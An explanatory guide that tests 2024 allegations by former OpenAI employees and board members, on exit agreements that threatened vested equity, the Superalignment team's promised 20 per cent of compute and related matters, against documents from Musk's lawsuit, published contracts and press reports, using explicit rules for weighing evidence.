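# Checking former AI employees' 2024 allegations against later documents

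## The 2024 allegations and how a document can test them

In 2024, several former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publicly accused it of neglecting safety. Two former board members made related accusations against its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two people from Google DeepMind, a rival developer, joined in complaints about the industry as a whole. Some of the accusations concerned a contract clause or a date, while others concerned the company's priorities or how dangerous its future products would be.

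In 2024 outsiders had little evidence besides the accusers' word and the company's replies. Since then a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, has made emails, corporate papers and sworn testimony public. OpenAI has also published more system cards (reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) and revised its safety framework, the rules that set out which risks it measures and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anyone can now check many of the 2024 claims against documents, though a single document rarely settles a whole accusation, and some claims could not be settled by any document.

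### The people and the order of events

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, but the nonprofit's board kept control, including the power to dismiss the chief executive.

The board used that power on 17 November 2023, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later, he was set to return. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, lost their board seats. So did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who stayed at the company for another six months. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had formed in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people.

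Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that he had thought of leaving before the firing, and that the removal of three directors who cared about AGI safety convinced him to go. He was among the first to leave.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The board fires Altman, who returns within days |
| April 2024 | Kokotajlo resigns; OpenAI fires Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team |
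| Mid-May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resign; Leike writes that safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products"; OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team; the first press report on its exit agreements appears |
| Late May 2024 | Toner and McCauley publish an article on AI regulation in *The Economist*; OpenAI sets up a new safety and security committee |
| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, publish an open letter on the right to warn about AI risks; Aschenbrenner gives his account of his dismissal |
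| July 2024 | Press reports describe hurried safety tests of the model GPT-4o |
| August 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI in federal court; Kokotajlo says that nearly half of the AGI safety staff have left |
| September 2024 | Toner and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, testify before a US Senate subcommittee |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, leaves and writes that no AI company is ready for it |

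These statements contain seven main allegations:

- OpenAI told departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned.
- It promised the Superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power, did not deliver it, and put products before safety.
- Some releases went ahead without approval from the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release.
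- Altman kept information from the company's board and misled its members.
- OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date.
- It dismissed Aschenbrenner in part because he had warned the board about weak security.
- AI companies know more about the risks of their systems than they tell governments or the public.

### Breaking an allegation into parts

Accusations like these usually come several at a time. Kokotajlo's August 2024 interview is good practice because staff numbers are not among the seven. He told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. He also said that those who left were "individually giving up", that people who tried to publish research on AGI risk faced a "chilling effect", that safety-minded staff were losing influence, and that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for it.

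Two team rosters, one from January and one from August, would show whether the headcount fell from 30 to 16, a loss of 14 people, or 47 per cent. Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and the co-founder John Schulman. Those ten account for most of the 14 if they all belonged to the original 30, but the category "working on AGI safety" is loosely defined.

Why they left is also a matter of fact, but it is harder to establish. The evidence would be in resignation letters and messages to colleagues, and Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone. Evidence of the chilling effect would be in documents such as draft papers with the communications department's objections in the margin, or a written rule about who approves publication. These are component claims, meaning checkable parts of the larger allegation, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

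Whether safety staff had lost influence is a judgement, and two honest people could disagree about it after looking at the same organisation chart. Whether OpenAI was close to AGI in 2024 is a forecast about later events, so no email from 2024 could settle it. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three well-known AI researchers, thought AGI was decades away and the fear of it overblown. If they were right, Kokotajlo's forecast was wrong, but his headcount was no less reliable. Judgements are still worth checking, since they normally rest on facts. Leike's line about shiny products is an opinion, but it can be partly checked against figures such as a budget for computing power.

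### Finding the record and weighing it

For each factual part of an allegation, it is useful to ask what records would exist if it were true. A contract that threatens someone's equity would exist in writing, probably in many copies. A release that skipped a review should leave a record of the launch date and either a later approval or none. A spoken assurance may leave no record unless someone complained about it in a message soon afterwards.

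A record's weight depends on who made it, when, and what that person stood to lose if it was false. A record made at the time of the events and before the dispute became public has an advantage because its writer was not yet arguing a case, although people do write emails to protect themselves. A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying, while an anonymous source risks much less. It also matters whether the speaker was in the room. Kokotajlo told Goldman that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seemed to have been "consolidating power" since November 2023, but he added that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. His account of that is an impression, but his account of who sat near him and later left is first-hand.

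Courts apply a stricter version of the same test. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Musk's lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, excluded a series of social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The order does not name him, but the date fits Leike. The posts were hearsay, which roughly means statements made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what they assert. The judge excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal for the same reason, even where McCauley had quoted it in her testimony. She allowed questions to Toner about the *Economist* article because Toner had helped to write it and could answer for it.

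The rule also kept OpenAI from showing the jury the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal, or the decisions of two state attorneys general who had not objected to the company's restructuring. None of these exclusions was a finding that the material was false. Outside a courtroom, Leike's posts remain good evidence of what he said he thought on the day he wrote them, and weaker evidence of what had happened inside the company.

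Secondary accounts need checking even on simple points. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* dates Musk's first complaint to February 2023, a year too early. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, an otherwise careful report on the verdict, dates the board's firing of Altman to 2024 instead of 2023. A date that matters to an allegation has to come from a source closer to the event.

### The arithmetic

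Some arithmetic helps to keep the weighing honest. All the numbers here are invented, and they estimate nothing that happened at OpenAI. Belief in a claim is easiest to handle as odds, and the rule for changing it, Bayes' theorem, is a multiplication:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it is false}}$$

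Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds (1 to 1) of being true, and then an internal message turns up. Such a message would have a 40 per cent chance of existing if the claim were true and a 2 per cent chance if it were false. Because the message is 20 times as likely if the claim is true, the odds become 20 to 1, and the reader's belief in the claim rises from 50 per cent to 20/21, or about 95 per cent. A reader who began at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) would reach only 20 to 9, or about 69 per cent.

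Suppose someone looks for a message and finds none. If the search would have succeeded only 10 per cent of the time even with a true claim, it had a 90 per cent chance of failing if the claim is true and a 100 per cent chance if it is false. Its failure lowers the odds that the claim is true from 1 to 0.9, and belief from 50 per cent to about 47. If the search would have succeeded 90 per cent of the time, its failure lowers belief to about 9 per cent. Lawyers selected the public exhibits from Musk's lawsuit to win a case about something else, so a fruitless search through them will often be closer to the 10 per cent search.

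Repeated reports can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two press reports are each four times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the factors multiply to 16 and confidence in the claim rises to about 94 per cent. If the second report merely repeats the first, only one factor of 4 applies and confidence rises to 80 per cent. This problem comes up constantly with the 2024 allegations because few people were speaking. Kokotajlo, for instance, gave interviews, signed the open letter in June, and in August wrote with Saunders to a Californian state senator about OpenAI's opposition to an AI safety bill. He counts as only one witness across all of these.

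A reader who finds each part of an allegation convincing can easily be too sure of the whole, which is another reason to keep the parts separate. If an allegation has three independent parts, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 73 per cent.

### The five verdicts

Nobody can measure the real likelihoods for events inside a company, so the verdicts use words and fixed rules in place of percentages. They depend on what counts as strong evidence. Any one of these is enough:

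- a contemporaneous record that nobody seriously disputes is genuine
- an admission by the side that it hurts
- two first-hand accounts that do not depend on each other, at least one of them under oath

| Verdict | For a component claim | For a whole allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Strong evidence supports it, and nothing of similar strength contradicts it | Every essential component earns "confirmed" |
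| Partly confirmed | Not used | At least one essential component earns "confirmed" and at least one does not |
| Contested | First-hand accounts or records conflict, and nothing stronger decides between them | No essential component earns "confirmed", and at least one is contested |
| Unverifiable | The public evidence is not strong in either direction, and no first-hand accounts conflict | No essential component earns "confirmed" or "contested" |
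| Refuted | Strong evidence contradicts it, and nothing of similar strength supports it | Strong evidence contradicts the component without which the accusation collapses; this overrides the other verdicts |

The essential components of an allegation are the facts that make it an accusation. Without this limit, trivial facts would turn every allegation into a half-truth. If an employee says that a company fired her for speaking up, and both sides agree that it fired her, the dismissal is background and the verdict depends on the reason. Judgements and forecasts don't get verdicts, but the facts they are based on do.

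A claim counts as contested only if someone in a position to know has specifically denied it. OpenAI replied to the August 2024 interview that it was proud of its record on safe systems and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial, which does not dispute any particular claim. Under these rules the headcount allegation is partly confirmed, because prominent safety researchers did leave, but without a staff list nobody can show that the headcount fell from thirty to sixteen. The absence of a document refutes a claim only if a search would very probably have found the document had it existed. "Unverifiable" describes the public evidence at a given date, so a later release can change the rating.

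### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The largest source of documents is the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, commonly called *Musk v. OpenAI*. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He first sued in a state court in San Francisco in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed again in federal court on 5 August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a money-making business without telling him. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, of helping them.

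Both sides had financial interests that could bias their accounts. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and in 2025 he led a group of investors who tried to buy the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit for about $97 billion. OpenAI filed counterclaims in April 2025 and has consistently said that Musk sued to hobble a competitor. Gonzalez Rogers let the jury hear about xAI because Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives" were at issue. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and that the company, then valued at $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* recounts that Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held a stake.

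The case is useful for checking the 2024 allegations because it forced people to produce documents and answer questions. OpenAI and Musk gave each other years of emails and messages in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over its relevant documents. In 2025 the lawyers took depositions, sworn pretrial testimony in which lawyers for both sides can ask questions, from witnesses including Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. In April 2025 twelve former employees who were not parties to the case asked to file a brief supporting the argument that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. They wrote it as part of a public fight, so it does not count as a contemporaneous record.

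OpenAI and Microsoft tried to end the case before trial and failed in January 2026, a ruling that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. Musk then cut it down himself. He dropped his fraud claims days before the opening, which left two of his original 26 claims for trial, by the count of Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. The two were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. (Other counts give three, because they include the claim that Microsoft aided the breach.)

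Jury selection took place in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and testimony began the next day. It ran for eleven days, with more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits (documents accepted as evidence). *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by three o'clock each afternoon, which is why so much of this material is now public. The order did not cover documents that the two sides had exchanged but never used.

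The trial was about credibility rather than safety practice. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who testified as an expert for Musk, offered no opinion on what OpenAI in particular had done about safety, and the judge barred him from telling the jury that AI might become catastrophic. Musk's lawyers used the insiders' evidence largely to attack Altman's honesty, drawing on testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Altman answered that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. The judge remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had emerged after two weeks of testimony.

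On 18 May, after less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide the merits of his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and The Ringer (2026) gives the other deadline in the case as two years. Old tweets, emails and draft investment terms suggested that, well before either cutoff, he already believed OpenAI was abandoning its purpose. Musk had described a slow realisation in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The advisory jury's finding did not bind the judge, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

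William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, called the decision technical. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and never reached the allegations themselves, which supports Molo on this narrow point. The verdict therefore gives no reason to believe or disbelieve what the former employees and directors said, and no court ruled on whether their accounts were true.

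Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo expected to ask the judge for permission to appeal while the remaining claims were still open. It is unclear whether Musk has filed that appeal. The rest of the case continued in the trial court. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and everything else that had no final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). On 10 August Musk responded to 127 allegations in OpenAI's counterclaims, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). A settlement through mediation would close those disputes without a finding on any of them.

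## Exit agreements that threatened departing employees' equity

The allegation about exit agreements is the easiest of the seven to check, because it concerns the wording of contracts and some former employees kept their copies. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made it public in the online magazine Vox on 17 May 2024. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the key passage. Departing employees had to promise not to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

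That passage is about what departing employees could lose. Whether OpenAI ever took away anyone's equity and whether its senior executives knew about the terms are separate questions, with different evidence for each.

### Vested equity and the steps for leaving

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's value that Vox reports often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages as she keeps working. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for Aestas, the holding company behind the "units" that staff received. A quarter of a grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Someone who left after two and a half years would have vested 62.5 per cent, the first 25 plus half of the remaining 75.

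Losing the unvested part on departure is normal. Employees in Silicon Valley tend to regard the vested part as theirs for good, like salary that has already reached their bank account. At OpenAI it came with a condition. The Aestas agreement and the departure papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to leavers, which Vox published, set out the following steps:

1. The employee accepts units on the condition that she will sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, when she leaves.
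2. She resigns, which starts a 60-day clock.
3. OpenAI sends her a letter repeating the condition, and a release that becomes void unless she signs it within seven days.
4. If she signs, she keeps her vested units and takes on the duties in the release.
5. If 60 days pass without a signed release, her units fall to zero, backdated to the day she left. She must also repay any distributions (payouts to unit holders) that she received after that day.

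Besides promising not to sue, the departing employee agreed in the release not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and investors, and it had no end date. She had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover her equity and its legal fees. Any dispute would go to private arbitration instead of open court.

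In return she received only the right to keep equity that she had already vested. There was no severance payment or other new benefit.

An employee could hardly have predicted the exit terms on criticism and secrecy from the Aestas agreement. It required "a general release of claims" in a form acceptable to the company, and it listed a few rights that the release could not take away, such as the right to indemnification. The list did not include free speech, but the clause did not mention criticism or secrecy either. Departing employees learned of those terms when they received the exit papers, and they had a week to decide.

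### The terms as published

Piper's description closely matches the text. The ban had no end date, so "for the rest of their lives" is fair. "Criticizing" is slightly too broad, since the ban covered only statements calculated to harm the company's reputation, but few people would risk millions of dollars by relying on that difference.

The release made its terms confidential but did not expressly say whether its existence was confidential too. Still, anyone who admitted to having promised not to disparage OpenAI would reveal one of the terms, and at least one signatory understood it that way. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion of which former staff were still bound, includes a former employee's account of being freed from the promise and then noticing that the duty not to acknowledge it remained. The former employee had to ask OpenAI's personnel department for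 permission to mention the promise, which it gave.

OpenAI has never disputed that the documents are genuine. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) quotes a memo to former staff in which OpenAI conceded that they might have been told to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision "in order to retain the Vested Units". Either the documents or this admission would be enough evidence. The whole allegation is **confirmed**, including the lasting ban on disparagement, the secrecy and the threat to vested equity.

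OpenAI staff also invoked the terms with departing employees, according to emails from spring 2024 that Vox published. When one employee asked for another week to study the papers, the company insisted on the seven-day deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

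### Whether OpenAI took anyone's equity

OpenAI denies that it ever carried out the threat. It told Vox on 22 May that it had never taken vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If that is true, OpenAI did not enforce its own rule, because the Aestas agreement stated that the units of a departing employee who didn't sign "shall be cancelled".

Very few departing employees tested the rule. Vox reported that most gave in to the pressure to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 without signing, so he took on no new duty of silence, though the confidentiality agreement that OpenAI staff signed on joining still applied. His refusal is the best-known case, but it cannot show what OpenAI would have done, because the policy changed before his 60-day deadline. That deadline fell on 31 May at the earliest, and OpenAI promised on 23 May to leave everyone's vested units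 alone.

Gadgetblog's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* mentions a former employee who refused to sign the agreement and so gave up equity worth several times their family's net worth. It was unclear at the time whether the policy change would restore the equity. The article describes what the former employee expected to lose and does not report that OpenAI cancelled the equity.

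The claim that OpenAI took vested equity is **unverifiable** on the public evidence. OpenAI's denial is probably true, because it is specific, the company has repeated it, and a single former employee with a cancellation notice could disprove it. But the denial is weak evidence of restraint, since a company rarely has to carry out a threat when nearly everyone complies.

Departing employees could also lose money if OpenAI barred them from selling the equity they kept. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets holders sell to approved buyers. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide who could take part. Vox reports that when one departing employee refused the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity. In the new papers, OpenAI warned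 that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He might never have been able to sell his units, but Altman could still have said accurately that nobody had clawed them back.

OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible former employees the chance to sell "at the same price", regardless of what they had signed. But CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees also usually had to wait months longer, and those who had joined competitors sold through a separate process. OpenAI explained that a combined sale would delay current staff, and that the law required it to give every seller in the same offer sensitive information, which a competitor's employee might see. These rules applied to people who left in general, so they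 don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for refusing to sign.

Former staff also worried about a clause that allowed OpenAI to buy out former employees at any time for "Fair Market Value". They had told the US tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when OpenAI granted them, and some feared that OpenAI could use the same figure to buy them out for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" over share sales but was far from the only company doing so.

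### The apology and the new paperwork

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that a provision about cancelling equity should never have been in any OpenAI document and promised that the company would not use it. He did not yet release the people who had already signed.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, promising not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their existing non-disparagement promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The exception covers agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg describes those released as a majority of past employees,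 but OpenAI did not publish a list, so outsiders cannot tell who is still bound.

The May promises did not settle the rules for share sales. Later that month, a former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers, and had received no answer when CNBC reported on this in June. Less than two weeks after that report, CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described a new policy that let current and former employees take part equally. Fortune (2024) later reported looser rules for a tender offer to sell shares to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, at $210 each.

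### What the executives knew

In his apology, Altman also denied knowing about the provision on cancelling equity, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later, Vox published documents bearing the names of several executives, including Altman.

| Document | Condition | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, 10 April 2023 | Units fall to zero unless the leaver signs a release within 60 days | Altman |
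| Separation letter, 2024 | The leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
| General release, 2024 | The leaver keeps vested units in return for the release, the secrecy and the ban on disparagement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Altman signed the Aestas agreement three times, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members. His signatures prove that he approved the agreement and had the chance to read it, and they make him responsible for its contents, but they don't prove that he read the clause on page 51 or remembered it a year later. Chief executives sign many long agreements on their lawyers' advice, and Altman would probably have signed this one whether or not he had noticed the clause, so his signatures are only weak evidence against his denial.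 Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, which means that the 2023 agreement carried over an existing rule.

Some employees had overlooked the danger too, although their own money was at stake. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee confirms having signed the secret release and is "pretty sure" they never thought of OpenAI clawing back the equity.

Altman said he had not known that departing employees could lose their equity, but a careful reader of the Aestas agreement, which he signed, would certainly have learned this. The agreement did not mention disparagement, so that reader would not have learned that departing employees had to stay silent. Altman could reply that he was talking about "exit docs" and that the Aestas agreement is not one, but the exit documents took their force from it.

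Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, and whether his statements contradicted his signature. OpenAI did not directly answer the first question and did not respond to the second. Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and had been working to fix the problem. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know, but his signature alone does not support that conclusion. An email to him about a departing employee who refused to sign, or a lawyer's note explaining the clause, would be much better evidence, and Vox reported neither. The claim that Altman knew is **contested** because his account conflicts with a document he signed.

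The evidence about the people below him is firmer. The separation letter is short and states the condition in plain language above Kwon's name. Kwon also told staff that "the team did catch this ~month ago", or around April 2024. That confirms that people in OpenAI's leadership circle, or working directly for it, knew about the problem weeks before the press did. It is less certain when Kwon himself first understood it. The word "catch" suggests that the team had discovered an oversight, which is odd because OpenAI's representatives were quoting the condition to departing employees that same spring.

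### Todor Markov's declaration

The most direct accusation against Altman came almost a year later, in April 2025, when twelve former employees tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, attached a declaration. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them. Markov inferred that Altman was probably also lying about other things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, which sets out its principles for developing AGI.

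According to Futurism, the accusation is based on Altman telling a staff meeting that he had not known about the clause, immediately before Vox published the signed documents. The timing fits Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), which reports that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, the day the Vox story appeared.

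Markov is a good witness to what Altman told the staff, which matches what Altman had already written in public. But Markov relied on the public Vox documents to judge whether Altman's statement was a lie, and did not claim to have seen Altman discuss the clause. Counting his declaration as new evidence of what Altman knew would therefore count those documents twice.

He had interests on both sides. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to what he said about Altman. Its statement defended the planned restructuring and noted that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, which has the same kind of corporate structure OpenAI wanted.

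The declaration never became evidence. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, had filed the brief as an amicus or "friend of the court" submission, which lets outsiders help a judge with legal questions. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused permission in her order on the motions to dismiss, writing that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide at that point. Facts normally reach a court through witnesses whom the other side can question, and an amicus brief would have bypassed that. She did not find that Markov was wrong. The 2026 trial did not settle the matter either, since the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

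### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported that by that summer one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained about the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. A contract that discourages such reports could break the rule even if the company never enforces it.

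The whistleblowers' lawyers summarised the case in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They accused OpenAI of four violations:

- Its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
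- Employees had to keep agreements confidential even when the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and present staff about their right to report violations.

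The release that Vox published partly supports these accusations. It required departing employees to get written consent from the chief operating officer before disclosing proprietary information, and that paragraph made no exception for disclosures to the authorities. But another part of the release said that nothing in it prevented an employee from filing charges with a federal agency or giving information to an investigation. That weakens the first two accusations, at least as applied to this document. The release also required employees to waive money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf, which is close to the fourth accusation, although the text did not mention SEC awards. The lawyers kept the complaint confidential, and it may rest on other agreements with stricter wording.

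On 1 August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements, a record of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation of OpenAI in that period (Grassley, 2024). He set a deadline of 15 August. OpenAI's answers would reveal much about how the consent rule had worked in practice, but they do not appear to be public.

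The SEC does not appear to have published any outcome of the complaint, whether a fine, a settlement or a decision not to act. It still pursues this kind of case. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) includes fines over employment agreements that discouraged whistleblowing, though its opening summary does not name the companies. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement, so the lack of a published outcome is weak evidence either way. The accusation that OpenAI's agreements broke the SEC's rule remains **unverifiable**.

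## The promised 20 per cent of computing power and the claim that products came before safety

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported on the posts the same day. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said the Superalignment team, which he had led with Ilya Sutskever, had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

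Compute means computing power, which in practice is time on the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models. OpenAI had publicly promised a large amount of it for the research that Leike's team did. Because a company can measure compute, his complaint about it is a factual claim that the right budget documents would settle. The line about shiny products is a judgement, so outsiders can test only the facts behind it, though other people who worked at OpenAI have given their own views under oath.

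### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, the post that announced its new team. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share of its existing compute, "over the next four years", to work on superintelligence alignment, which is the problem of how to make AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend.

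Leike and Sutskever wrote the post, so Leike shares the blame for any vagueness in it. He seems to have thought the amount was generous. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The pledge is clearest about the total from which OpenAI would take the 20 per cent. The phrase "secured to date" limits that total to the compute OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, so later purchases did not add to the promise. People often describe the pledge as 20 per cent of all OpenAI's computing power, which would be a much bigger promise from a growing company.

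The timing is much less clear. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody had ever set out how to calculate the 20 per cent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Some of this confusion comes from the word "compute", which can refer to machines or to the work they do. Suppose a company has 100 machines and promises its researchers 20 per cent of its compute over four years. This could mean that the researchers get 20 machines for all four years. It could also mean that they get a fixed amount of machine time, equal to a fifth of what the 100 machines can do in one year, and use an average of 5 per cent of the company's capacity over the four years. Both are natural ways to read the sentence, but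 the first gives the researchers four times as much computing.

It is also unclear who was supposed to receive the compute. In the short version, OpenAI seems to have promised it to the new team, because it refers to "this effort". In the fuller version, OpenAI promised it to a research problem, called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute. So the text does not support the common belief that the whole 20 per cent belonged to Leike's team. But OpenAI also described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. The most natural reading is that any team could use the 20 per cent, but only for work on superintelligence alignment.

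### What the team received

Fortune published the earliest detailed account, an article by Kahn, on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's posts. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. The team instead received a share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. These people agreed that the share never came close to 20 per cent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

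Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for projects that came up between the quarterly budget meetings. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team published research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas.

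Five sources supported Leike's account and said that the problems got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that, and they considered him the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source also described a shortage but disagreed about the cause, saying that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

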